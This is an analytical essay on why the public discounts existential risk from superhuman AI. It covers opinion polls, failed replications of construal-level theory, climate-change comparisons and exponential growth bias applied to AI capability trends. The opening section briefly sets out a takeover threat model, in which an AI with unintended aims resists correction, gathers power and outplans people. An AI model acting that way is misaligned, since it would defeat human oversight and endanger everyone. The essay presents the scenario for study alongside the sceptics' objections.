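# Why people dismiss the risk of superhuman AI as unreal

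## What it means to dismiss a threat as unreal

Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers, including people who work at those companies, think it could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Many people who hear this do not believe it, and others say they believe it but carry on much as before. Psychologists and campaigners have proposed a range of explanations, including that the danger seems far away, that people misjudge fast growth, that nobody has lived through anything like it, and that everyone else looks calm. The causes of the reaction do not show whether it is a mistake, because people can dismiss a false alarm for bad reasons or a real threat for reasons that looked good at the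 time.

The argument for the risk is that AI systems keep getting more capable, and developers may at some point build one that surpasses people at science, engineering, persuasion and planning. Such a system would probably pursue goals, because a system that can carry out long projects unaided is worth a lot of money. Its goals would come from training rather than explicit instructions, and training that produces good behaviour in tests may still leave it with aims its developers did not intend. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a system with the wrong aims would have a reason to resist correction and gather power. If it also planned better than people do, they might fail to stop it. A person or government could also use such a system to do the damage on purpose, even if the system itself had no wrong aims. Sceptics object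 to every step. They doubt that present methods lead to superhuman AI, or think that training will give systems good enough aims, or expect people to notice trouble early and the physical world to slow any takeover.

Since the main route needs every step to hold, modest doubts compound. Someone who gives each of four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with about a 6% chance that all four hold (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). At 90% per step, the chance is about 66%. So two people who disagree moderately about each step can disagree much more about the conclusion.

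### Belief, worry and priority

"Dismissal" can refer to at least three responses. A person may judge the catastrophe improbable, which means they have a low credence, or estimate of how probable a claim is. Another may accept that it could well happen and feel no alarm. Their credence is high, but their felt risk, the worry or alarm they have about the danger, is low. A third may be thoroughly worried and still put other matters first. For that person, AI has low salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) defines salience as an issue's rank among the problems that the public thinks important.

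A person's felt risk can be low even when they judge the danger to be large and important. In an invented example, a pollster asks a nurse named Marta for the chance that AI ends in catastrophe within her children's lifetimes, and she says 20%. She feels little as she says it, about as much as when she reads that the sun will one day burn out. But she considers 20% very high for such an outcome, and she names AI as one of the two most important problems facing her country.

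Marta might still put the risk at 20% and be frightened enough to lose some sleep, but name health care and housing when the pollster asks about important problems, because her father needs care and her rent has gone up. In that case, only salience is low. If she instead put the risk at one in a thousand, but still hated the thought of it and wanted the government to deal with it first because so much is at stake, only her credence would be low. That would be coherent, just as people sensibly insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

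The distinction matters because what explains one response may not explain another. A tendency to underestimate fast growth could lower Marta's estimate of the risk, but it could not explain why an estimate she already accepts does not worry her.

### What people say they believe

In a YouGov and Yahoo News poll of 1,770 US adults, conducted from 23 to 27 October 2025, 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity at some point in the future, and 63% that it would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it (YouGov, 2025). On the face of it, only a minority thought either outcome unlikely.

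There are good reasons to discount this. Only 20% chose "very likely" for the destruction of humanity, and only 14% chose "not likely at all". The remaining two-thirds chose "somewhat likely" or "not very likely", and it is unclear what probabilities they had in mind. One person may mean 60% by "somewhat likely", while another may mean only that it could happen, and would say 5% if pressed for a number. YouGov also gave no date, so a respondent who expects the destruction of humanity in three centuries counts the same as one who expects it in ten years. Nor did it offer a "not sure" option, which 13% of respondents had chosen on the previous question, about AI's overall effect on humanity.

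Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to a statement regardless of its content, is a further problem, and the rest of YouGov's list gives a way to look for it. Some 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have accepted both statements. The two are hard to reconcile, though they do not strictly contradict each other, since people lose control of plenty of things less intelligent than they are. All five predictions, hopeful and grim, drew between 53% and 64% agreement. Yet only 47% said that AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so roughly 6% or more of the sample thought AI likely to destroy humanity but did not call its effect mostly negative.

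A pollster could measure this bias by giving a random half of the sample the reverse statement, that AI will *not* destroy humanity. Without that check, it seems safest to say that about a fifth of American adults agreed firmly and another third less firmly. Some of them may have agreed only because the pollster presented the statement to them.

Other pollsters worded the question differently and got lower figures. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In October 2026 Ipsos asked Americans to grade several possible consequences of AI's growth, in a poll ABC News published as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). According to the text carried by The Pulse of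 NH, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Far more saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%), eliminate many jobs (65%) or leave people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%). "High risk" is ambiguous in its own way, because people can call a risk high when the outcome would be very bad, so someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might reasonably call that a high risk.

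The differences between these results probably come largely from who answered (all adults in one case, registered voters in another), how the questions were worded and which answers were offered. It would therefore be a mistake to read the results as a trend, although in date order they appear to show belief in AI extinction halving between October 2025 and June 2026 and then recovering slightly.

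Still, Trippenbach and colleagues interpret earlier research as showing that most of the public and most experts consider catastrophic outcomes from AI unlikely. The polls show that people who say otherwise are at least a large minority, and a slim majority under YouGov's wording.

### What people say they worry about

Pollsters mostly measure felt risk by asking people how concerned they are, but the question is ambiguous. A respondent can say "very concerned" because she thinks AI may well kill everyone, or because she thinks it would be dreadful if it did, even if she is nearly certain it won't. People can also tick "somewhat concerned" without feeling alarmed.

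Comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, according to the research publication Our World in Data, so one question that YouGov has repeated is especially useful. It is about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. YouGov asked 20,810 US adults this question in April 2023 and 1,989 that November (the November survey is YouGov, 2023). The figure for the end of 2024 comes from MarketingProfs, and those for March and June 2025 come from YouGov (2025).

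| When YouGov asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The ten-point fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to attribute to sampling error. The rise in 2025 is less certain. YouGov gives a margin of error of about four points for its June sample. If the March sample was of similar size, the margin on the difference between the two is nearly six points, about as large as the rise. The share of Americans who said they were concerned about extinction did not climb steadily over these 26 months, even though AI systems became far more capable, and it ended slightly below where it began.

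Later polls cannot simply extend the table, because they asked different questions. In February and March 2026 YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 43%, because "could potentially threaten" is a very weak claim about a danger, and being somewhat concerned about it commits a respondent to very little. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from its March 2026 poll, on whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% said more harm, little changed from March, even though the poll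 followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. This is only indirect evidence of how people view the threat to survival, but it gives no sign of a general swing in mood over the summer.

*People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), from the survey company Verasight, shows how much wording can affect people's answers. It found 69% of US adults concerned about AI "dominating humans", only a month after YouGov found 43% concerned about extinction. Domination is a vaguer and milder fate than extinction, which must account for some of the gap. The answer scale probably accounts for some of it too. Verasight offered three degrees of concern ("extremely", "very" and "somewhat") but only one unconcerned answer, "not at all", so a mildly sceptical person who would have chosen "not very concerned" had to move up or down. The share who were extremely or very concerned was 41%.

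A few surveys come closer to asking about feelings. In a survey that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens pick any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI. 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". The most popular word is a mild one, since people can be cautious about small risks too.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. In data from spring 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. No AI fear had reached the top ten before. Americans do worry about AI, although people who use it a lot worry less. But the AI fears that Marketplace lists concern politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and personal relationships, and none concerns extinction or a loss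 of control.

Other polls also separate fear of AI from fear of AI acting by itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative. But when Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52% are not necessarily dismissing existential risk, because the argument for it also covers misuse. They may have that version in mind, or they may be thinking of fraud and deepfakes. Still, a headline figure for "worry about AI" overstates worry about superhuman AI, perhaps by a lot.

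### Where AI ranks

To measure salience, a survey has to ask people to weigh AI against other issues. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take up AI as a cause, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, and it presented the results in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, report that respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. They also report that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Extinction is only one of the concerns people might have about AI, so if AI as a whole ranks low, extinction by AI can hardly rank higher.

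The source is an organisation that campaigns on AI, and its interests could favour either result. It would presumably have liked a higher rank, but the paper argues that campaigners should drop extinction and talk about jobs and children, and low salience supports that argument. The paper's own test of messages also supported it. Some of the paper's evidence does not come from polls. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the publicity of the preceding years, including a well-known 2023 public statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI.

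The Argument's poll is more telling than Seismic's because it measured belief and priority in the same people. It found that 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% did the first but not the second. That leaves about 2% who did both and about 4% who put AI in their top two without calling extinction likely. So AI was a top-two issue for about 7% of voters who called extinction likely (2 out of 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73), and the figures are too heavily rounded to tell these rates apart. Calling extinction likely had almost no bearing on whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue.

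Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleagues think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move very quickly. This is a conjecture, supported mainly by an analogy with abortion politics after Roe v. Wade was overturned. The "don't care" in the title is also stronger than the data support, since a voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still care a good deal about a third.

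Another poll found AI higher among people's concerns. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including all five of Seismic's. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. AI may have become a higher priority between June 2025 and June 2026. People may also mention AI more readily when they can name several concerns and are told to think five years ahead than when they must name the two issues that matter most today. The surveys differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right. "AI development" also covers jobs and other issues, so a third of respondents could worry about it while very few worry about extinction.

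Rating a threat as important is also different from ranking it above other concerns. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported on 8 October that about eight in ten US adults polled by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This doesn't establish high salience, because respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important. About as many gave the same rating to protecting workers, and most gave it to growing the economy and limiting environmental harm.

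In YouGov's April 2023 polling, at least four other possible causes of human extinction each concerned more people than AI did. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

People can take in the risk of AI and still rank it low. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He brought up the film *Terminator*, said he did not know where things would land, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone who thinks that may believe the risk is likely and worry about it a lot, yet still focus on things he can affect.

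### The puzzle

Much of the muted response to AI risk comes from people who don't think catastrophe is likely. In The Argument's poll, 73% of voters did not call extinction likely, so it is unsurprising that they put other issues first. That does not explain the response of the remaining 27%. These people also don't seem indifferent to measures that others would carry out, since 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A sizeable number of people therefore agree that AI may well end humanity and favour doing something about it, but hardly treat it as pressing.

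People may say "likely" only because a pollster asked, while the probability they act on is close to zero. The odd overlaps in YouGov's October survey suggest that this is true of at least some respondents. Or people may mean what they say, but something keeps them from becoming alarmed or treating the risk as a priority. Either explanation would account for The Argument's finding that believers were hardly more likely than others to rank AI highly. To tell the two apart, a pollster would have to ask the same people for a numerical probability, how often they think about the subject, and what they would give up to lower that probability.

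## Psychological distance: the theory and its failed replications

Some people who say an AI catastrophe is likely presumably believe it, yet they do not seem alarmed. A popular explanation is psychological distance, which is how distant something seems in time, place, social connection or likelihood. The Argument's pollsters seem to rely on this idea when they say the danger feels theoretical to voters, as do campaigners who would rather talk about jobs than extinction.

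The idea owes much of its scientific standing to construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. Construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person mentally represents something. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman applied the theory only to time. They argued that people picture a far-off event through a few abstract features that seem to capture its essence, and a near one through concrete and incidental details. Their fuller statement, *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), extended the claim to distant places, other people and hypothetical events. In each case, people measure the distance from themselves, here and now.

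*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the theory with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love. The day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. People might sensibly think this way because, according to *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a defence of the theory, the higher-level features of things change less over distance. A guest cannot know a year in advance which bus she will need, but she can be fairly sure what the wedding will be for.

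Trope and Liberman also claim that the four distances are linked in people's minds and have similar effects on what people predict, prefer and do.

### From abstraction to indifference

The theory can explain why people would feel little about a threat only if abstract thoughts also carry less emotion than concrete ones. If they do, someone who thinks of AI catastrophe as "the loss of humanity's future" would feel less than someone who pictures the electricity failing on her own street and nobody being able to restore it.

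Some evidence does connect distance with emotion. *Affect as a Decision System of the Present* (Pham, 2012) reports five experiments from consumer psychology. When an outcome was close to the present, rather than further in the future or the past, people leaned more towards the option that felt better, and feelings unrelated to the options had more influence on their evaluations. But Pham links the effect to how informative people consider their feelings when they judge near events. This is a different mechanism from abstraction, so the effect could be real even if distance does not make anyone think more abstractly. The effect also concerns how much people use their feelings when they judge, and a person can feel dread about something but set that feeling aside when judging it.

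The theory does not clearly predict that distance dulls people's reactions. In 2008 Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts were psychologically distant. Gong and Medin later found the opposite. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, by Žeželj and Jokić (2014), reports four larger studies meant to resolve the conflict. They showed no systematic effect of distance in time, but their result for social distance agreed with the original one. If distance makes people rely more on abstract principles, they might give more weight to the principle that humanity should survive when the threat is far away.

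According to Freitas, Langsam and colleagues (2008), the theory has also clarified when people decide by how desirable something is, such as how interesting a concert will be, and when by how feasible it is, such as what the ticket costs. Desirability is supposed to count for more when an event is far off. The truck driver who said he had nothing he could do to control AI was thinking about feasibility, which the theory expects for near events. One remark proves little, but this one shows how loosely "it feels distant" fits the theory's predictions.

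### Superhuman AI at four distances

Superhuman AI can seem far off, most obviously in time. Someone who expects it in 2070 may think of it as a problem for other people and, according to the theory, will also picture it vaguely.

Likelihood fits well too. No superhuman AI exists yet, so any catastrophe it might cause is hypothetical, and many people think it improbable.

Spatial distance fits AI risk less well. A catastrophe that killed everyone would happen in every town, and people already use AI on their own phones. However, the companies building the most capable systems work in a handful of cities, and most people never see the data centres where the systems run. People might therefore see AI as near but still think of an AI catastrophe as remote.

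Social distance depends on whom a person imagines as the victims. Future generations are strangers to her, but if she thinks extinction could come in her lifetime, the victims include her and her family.

Counting likelihood as a kind of distance makes the explanation partly circular. If improbable events are distant by definition, then saying that people find AI catastrophe improbable because it is psychologically distant partly means that they find it improbable because they find it improbable. Distance could explain why Marta, the nurse in the earlier example, feels little about a risk she puts at 20%, but distance in likelihood cannot explain why someone else puts the risk at one in a thousand.

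AI catastrophe might also seem remote because of how people describe it. Trope and Liberman hold that distance and abstraction influence each other, and *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory*, a recent paper that builds on their work, repeats the claim that thinking about something abstractly can make it seem further away. The argument for AI risk is about capabilities, goals and resources, and hardly mentions particular places or people. It might make the danger feel far off even to someone who expects superhuman AI within five years, because a nearer date would not make the argument less abstract.

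### The original experiment

The first study in a 1998 paper by Liberman and Trope was an early and influential test of the theory. According to Calderon and colleagues, 32 participants imagined doing 19 everyday activities, either "tomorrow" or at some point in the next year. For each activity, they chose between a concrete and an abstract description. For "locking a door", the options were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Each participant's score was the number of abstract descriptions they chose.

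The activities came from the Behavior Identification Form, a 25-item questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It has become the most widely used measure of abstraction in this field. Freitas and colleagues note that people can describe another item, "joining the army", as "signing up" or as "promoting the nation's defense". Liberman and Trope left this item out because they thought it did not suit their participants.

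Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, a large effect (*d* = 0.92). The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.92 means that a randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But the estimate is very imprecise because the sample had only 32 people. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18, a small effect, to 1.66, a very large one.

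### CLIMR

Calderon and colleagues repeated this study on a far larger scale in the Construal Level International Multilab Replication (CLIMR). It was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the method before anyone collected data. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable answers from 11,775 people. The participants' median age was 20, and about 69% were women.

The team randomly assigned each person to one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and then to a near or distant version. Everyone completed some or all of the Behavior Identification Form. The experiments on time and place closely followed earlier studies. The team found no suitable earlier study for social distance or likelihood, so it adapted the same designs. In the table, a positive number means people in the distant version gave more abstract answers, as the theory predicts.

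| Distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect (d) | CLIMR effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Place | A new home just outside one's own city, or near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social connection | Imagining a person like oneself, or unlike oneself | | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
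| Likelihood | A 95% chance that a friend will move house, or a 5% chance | | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

Only the result for time supports the theory, and the effect is tiny. People who imagined tomorrow chose an average of 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined next year chose 9.41, a difference of about a third of one answer. A randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would outscore one from the "tomorrow" group about 52% of the time, compared with 74% on the original estimate. The results for place and likelihood are compatible with no effect.

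The small effect for time also casts doubt on earlier experiments on distance and abstraction. Calderon and colleagues calculated that researchers would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The median sample in those earlier experiments was 70, which gives about a 5% chance. If the true effects are this small, the many positive results probably come in large part from chance and from journals' preference for positive findings.

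Other researchers had already doubted the evidence for the theory. A 2015 meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues pooled published and unpublished experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024, and Calderon and colleagues report that correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate to nearly zero. *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, a 2022 blog post on Replication Index, found no credible evidence for the theory's effects and offered this conclusion as an advance prediction of CLIMR's outcome. The post acknowledged that such a large sample might still produce a statistically significant result, as it did for distance in time.

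### Why the social result came out backwards

The effect for social distance was the largest of the four, but it was the opposite of what the theory predicts. People gave more abstract answers about a person similar to themselves than about someone dissimilar.

A reviewer had spotted the likely reason before the experiment began. The abstract answers on the questionnaire also tend to be more pleasant. For example, "securing the house" sounds worthier than "putting a key in the lock". Calderon and colleagues had roughly 300 people compare each pair of answers, and the participants rated the abstract ones as clearly more positive (d = 0.75).

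In the experiment, a 24-year-old British woman might have been asked to imagine either Hannah, who is 26 and shares several of her interests, or Paul, who is 44, had a very different education and shares none of them. Participants tended to describe people like Hannah in more flattering terms, and the flattering terms were usually the abstract ones. Once the team adjusted for pleasantness, the effect disappeared (d = 0.006).

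The same adjustment raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, and left the effects of place and likelihood close to zero. For time, five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction. That should not happen if people universally think about later events more abstractly.

The Behavior Identification Form does respond to abstract thinking, which is evidence against blaming the failed replications on a poor questionnaire. When the lead researchers told people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms, scores differed by 1.42 standard deviations. But the form measures only one kind of abstraction, whether people think about why or how they do something. The theory also covers other kinds, such as how broadly people sort things into categories, which CLIMR did not test.

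### The defence, and a second test

The theory's defenders replied to CLIMR in the same journal with *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants were inattentive, that some were not reading in their native language, and that translations lost the materials' original intent. They also argue that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or confounded with pleasantness, and that the checks on them did not test the actual manipulations. They point to recent large, preregistered studies that support the theory, and report an effect of distance in time both in a reanalysis of some of CLIMR's data and in a new study of their own.

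Some of these objections have merit. About 17% of participants, and more than a fifth in the experiment on time, could not correctly answer a simple question about what they had just been told to imagine. The checks also used reworded instructions and were given to people who had taken part in a different experiment.

It is much less clear that these flaws hid a large effect. Dropping the people who failed the comprehension question left the estimate for time at 0.08, although the interval then just included zero. If bad translations had hidden the effect, it should have varied by language, but Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that it did across 15 languages. That comparison does not settle the point about non-native speakers, who could be in any of the samples. CLIMR itself found an effect of time, so its more important disagreement with the reanalysis is about the size of that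 effect and about the other three distances.

The theory may also fare better when the same people respond to both near and distant events. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* used this design with a refined measure of abstraction and found a significant effect of distance in time. However, people who see both versions may guess what the experimenter expects. The design may still be closer to how people set priorities, since voters who rank AI against the cost of living also compare a remote concern with a near one.

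A second commentary in the journal, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises doubts about CLIMR's design and measurement. It focuses more on how psychologists should revise a theory as evidence accumulates than on whether this one has succeeded or failed.

The defenders' complaints about CLIMR's materials are harder to apply to a separate test. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference in Budapest that June, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies, each with 2.5 times the original number of participants, for a total of 6,513 people. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average effect was smaller than a correlation of 0.10, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.2.

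Conference presentations get less scrutiny than journal articles, so the audit should count for somewhat less than CLIMR. But the two support each other. CLIMR is precise but relied on a single questionnaire. The audit had smaller samples for each study, but the researchers selected their targets at random, so it is hard to argue that they chose weak ones.

The evidence for treating likelihood as a psychological distance was already weak before either project. Calderon (2020) and three co-authors closely repeated two of the original experiments with 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals, and found the effect in neither. When they combined the available evidence, studies with larger samples showed smaller effects. They advised against treating likelihood as a psychological distance until better tests had established the link. This is a problem for applying the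 theory to AI, because likelihood is one of the two dimensions on which superhuman AI most obviously seems far away.

### The same idea in climate change

Researchers and campaigners have often used psychological distance to explain inaction on climate change. They reasoned that people do little because they expect the harm to fall on remote places in the far future. If so, a campaign that shows people floods in their own county should get them to do more.

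Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, systematically reviewed the research and found little support for the idea that people fail to act on climate change because it seems distant. Opinion polls show that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. Those who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem nearer does not reliably lead people to act.

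Other studies did find a connection between distance and action. But *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a paper on hikers affected by wildfires on the Pacific Crest Trail, cites researchers who warn that many of these findings are correlational. People who already care about the climate may read more about it and notice local effects, so their concern could be what makes climate change seem near. Political views could also influence both. The paper says there is little evidence that reducing distance alone leads people to act.

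Experiments can avoid this problem, and *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* reports two that varied how near climate change seemed. When judging the risk and deciding what to support, participants who focused on distant effects relied more on their scepticism, while those who focused on near effects relied more on fear. This fits a more careful reading of construal-level theory, in which a change in distance alters what people base their decision on, without itself making them more or less willing to act.

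If the same is true of AI, making the danger feel closer would most affect people who already fear it, and might have very little effect on people who don't.

But the evidence for this is mixed. The predicted combined effect of fear and nearness appeared only when participants reported how afraid they were, not when the experimenters manipulated fear. The manipulation was the better test of cause and effect, because people who report more fear may differ from others in many ways, including how much they cared about the climate before the study.

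Climate change is an imperfect guide to AI because people can already see heatwaves and floods, but nobody has seen a superhuman AI. If most people already see climate change as near, that could be one reason campaigns to make it feel closer achieve so little. An AI catastrophe may seem further away, so making it feel closer might have more effect. But applying the theory to AI requires evidence about AI, because the evidence from climate change does not support a general rule that distance prevents action.

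### What distance can still explain

People do experience some things as further away than others. When Calderon and colleagues asked participants how distant the situations felt, ratings for the near and distant versions differed by 0.98 standard deviations for time, 1.22 for place, 1.58 for social connection and 1.98 for likelihood. The theory's defenders dispute how well these questions matched the experiments, but it would be strange if next year did not feel further off than tomorrow. People who say AI catastrophe feels remote are probably describing their experience accurately.

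It is uncertain whether that feeling makes their thinking abstract, and whether abstract thinking then keeps them from worrying or acting. Suppose the link between abstraction and worry is strong, so that worry falls by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in abstraction. On CLIMR's estimate for time, moving an event from tomorrow to next year makes thinking 0.08 standard deviations more abstract, which would reduce worry by 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 standard deviations. YouGov found in June 2025 that 43% of people were concerned about extinction from AI. If worry follows a bell curve, a change of that size would lower the figure to about 41%.

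CLIMR did not test intervals of decades, which might have a larger effect than a year, and its activities were things like painting a room, not threats to anyone's life. But laboratories whose participants felt the distances more strongly did not find larger effects on abstraction, so there is little reason to expect that more distance would produce the effect the theory predicts.

Distance could also affect how people respond to a risk without making them think about it more abstractly. Pham's experiments suggest that people give their feelings less weight when an outcome is far away, and CLIMR did not test that. People may also put off worrying about a distant danger because they expect to have time to deal with it later. That can be a good reason if they are right about how much time there is.

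## Why the date looks far off: growth and discounting

How much time people think they have depends partly on how fast they expect AI to improve, and people tend to underestimate exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. The tendency to underestimate such growth is called exponential growth bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines accurately but often underestimated exponential curves.

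In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be in 1979, five years after the last figure. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if the pattern held. Ninety percent of participants predicted less than half of that.

A simple formula describes such answers. If the true series is y = e^(bx), where b sets how fast it grows, each step multiplies the last value by e^b. People continue the series as if each step multiplied it by αe^(βb), and someone with no bias would have α = 1 and β = 1. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, α was about 1 in the 1975 study, but β was typically below 0.2. In the pollution series b is 1, so the index grows by 172% a year. A person with a β of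 0.2 would treat it as growing by 22% a year and predict about 400 for 1979.

Longer series do not help, as the title of that paper indicates. People do better with numbers that shrink, such as land per person instead of population. Even then, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that only about a quarter of those given numbers answered correctly. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) as evidence that even highly educated people who know about the bias still show it.

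In the 1975 task, 22,000 is the right answer only if pollution keeps multiplying at the same rate. Someone who expected the government to step in could sensibly have given a much lower number. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) even presents the study as an example of flawed research.

But the bias also appears where this objection has less force. A savings account with a fixed interest rate does grow exponentially, yet in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) a majority of participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 5% interest, $10,000 would grow to about $70,000 in that time, while straight-line growth would give only $30,000. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) gave people several weeks of real COVID-19 case counts and asked them to predict later ones.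 Their predictions were too low, and more so in countries further into their outbreaks, so living through the growth had apparently not taught people to expect it. Showing them the earlier counts as numbers, without a graph, reduced the bias.

### The same two points, extended three ways

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it. In METR's January 2026 table, published with *Time Horizon 1.1*, the figure was 60 minutes for a model the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025 and 320 minutes for one it released that November.

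That is a gain of 260 minutes in nine months. Someone who expects the same gain each month would add another 347 minutes over the next year and predict about 11 hours. But the figure had also multiplied by more than five, doubling about every 3.7 months. If it doubled every four months, a slightly slower pace, it would reach about 43 hours after a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a longer-run trend, in which AI capabilities double every seven months. The last column below shows when the figure would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, under each method.

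| Method | November 2026 | November 2027 | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 11 hours | 17 hours | around 2370 |
| Doubling every seven months | 17 hours | 57 hours | late 2030 |
| Doubling every four months | 43 hours | 341 hours | autumn 2028 |

After one year, the straight line and the fastest curve differ by a factor of four, but the dates they give for when AI could do a year's work are more than three centuries apart. Someone with a strong growth bias could therefore accept METR's data and still think the subject belongs to the distant future.

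These extrapolations from two data points are not forecasts. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not use them to confirm the 43-hour figure. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

An AI that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous, either. A system that can finish a month of programming unaided may have harmless aims, or lack the other skills that a takeover would require. The length of task a model can handle also depends heavily on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software tasks whose results are easy to check, models can handle work about 20 times longer than METR's tasks suggest. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the length is two or three times shorter than METR's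 tasks suggest.

### Exponentials end

People can also err by extending an exponential too far. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the phenomena people describe as exponential eventually hit some limit, so a logistic curve may fit better in the long run. This S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential at first, but its growth later slows towards a ceiling. An epidemic, for example, runs out of people to infect. AI developers could run short of money, chips or electricity, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue.

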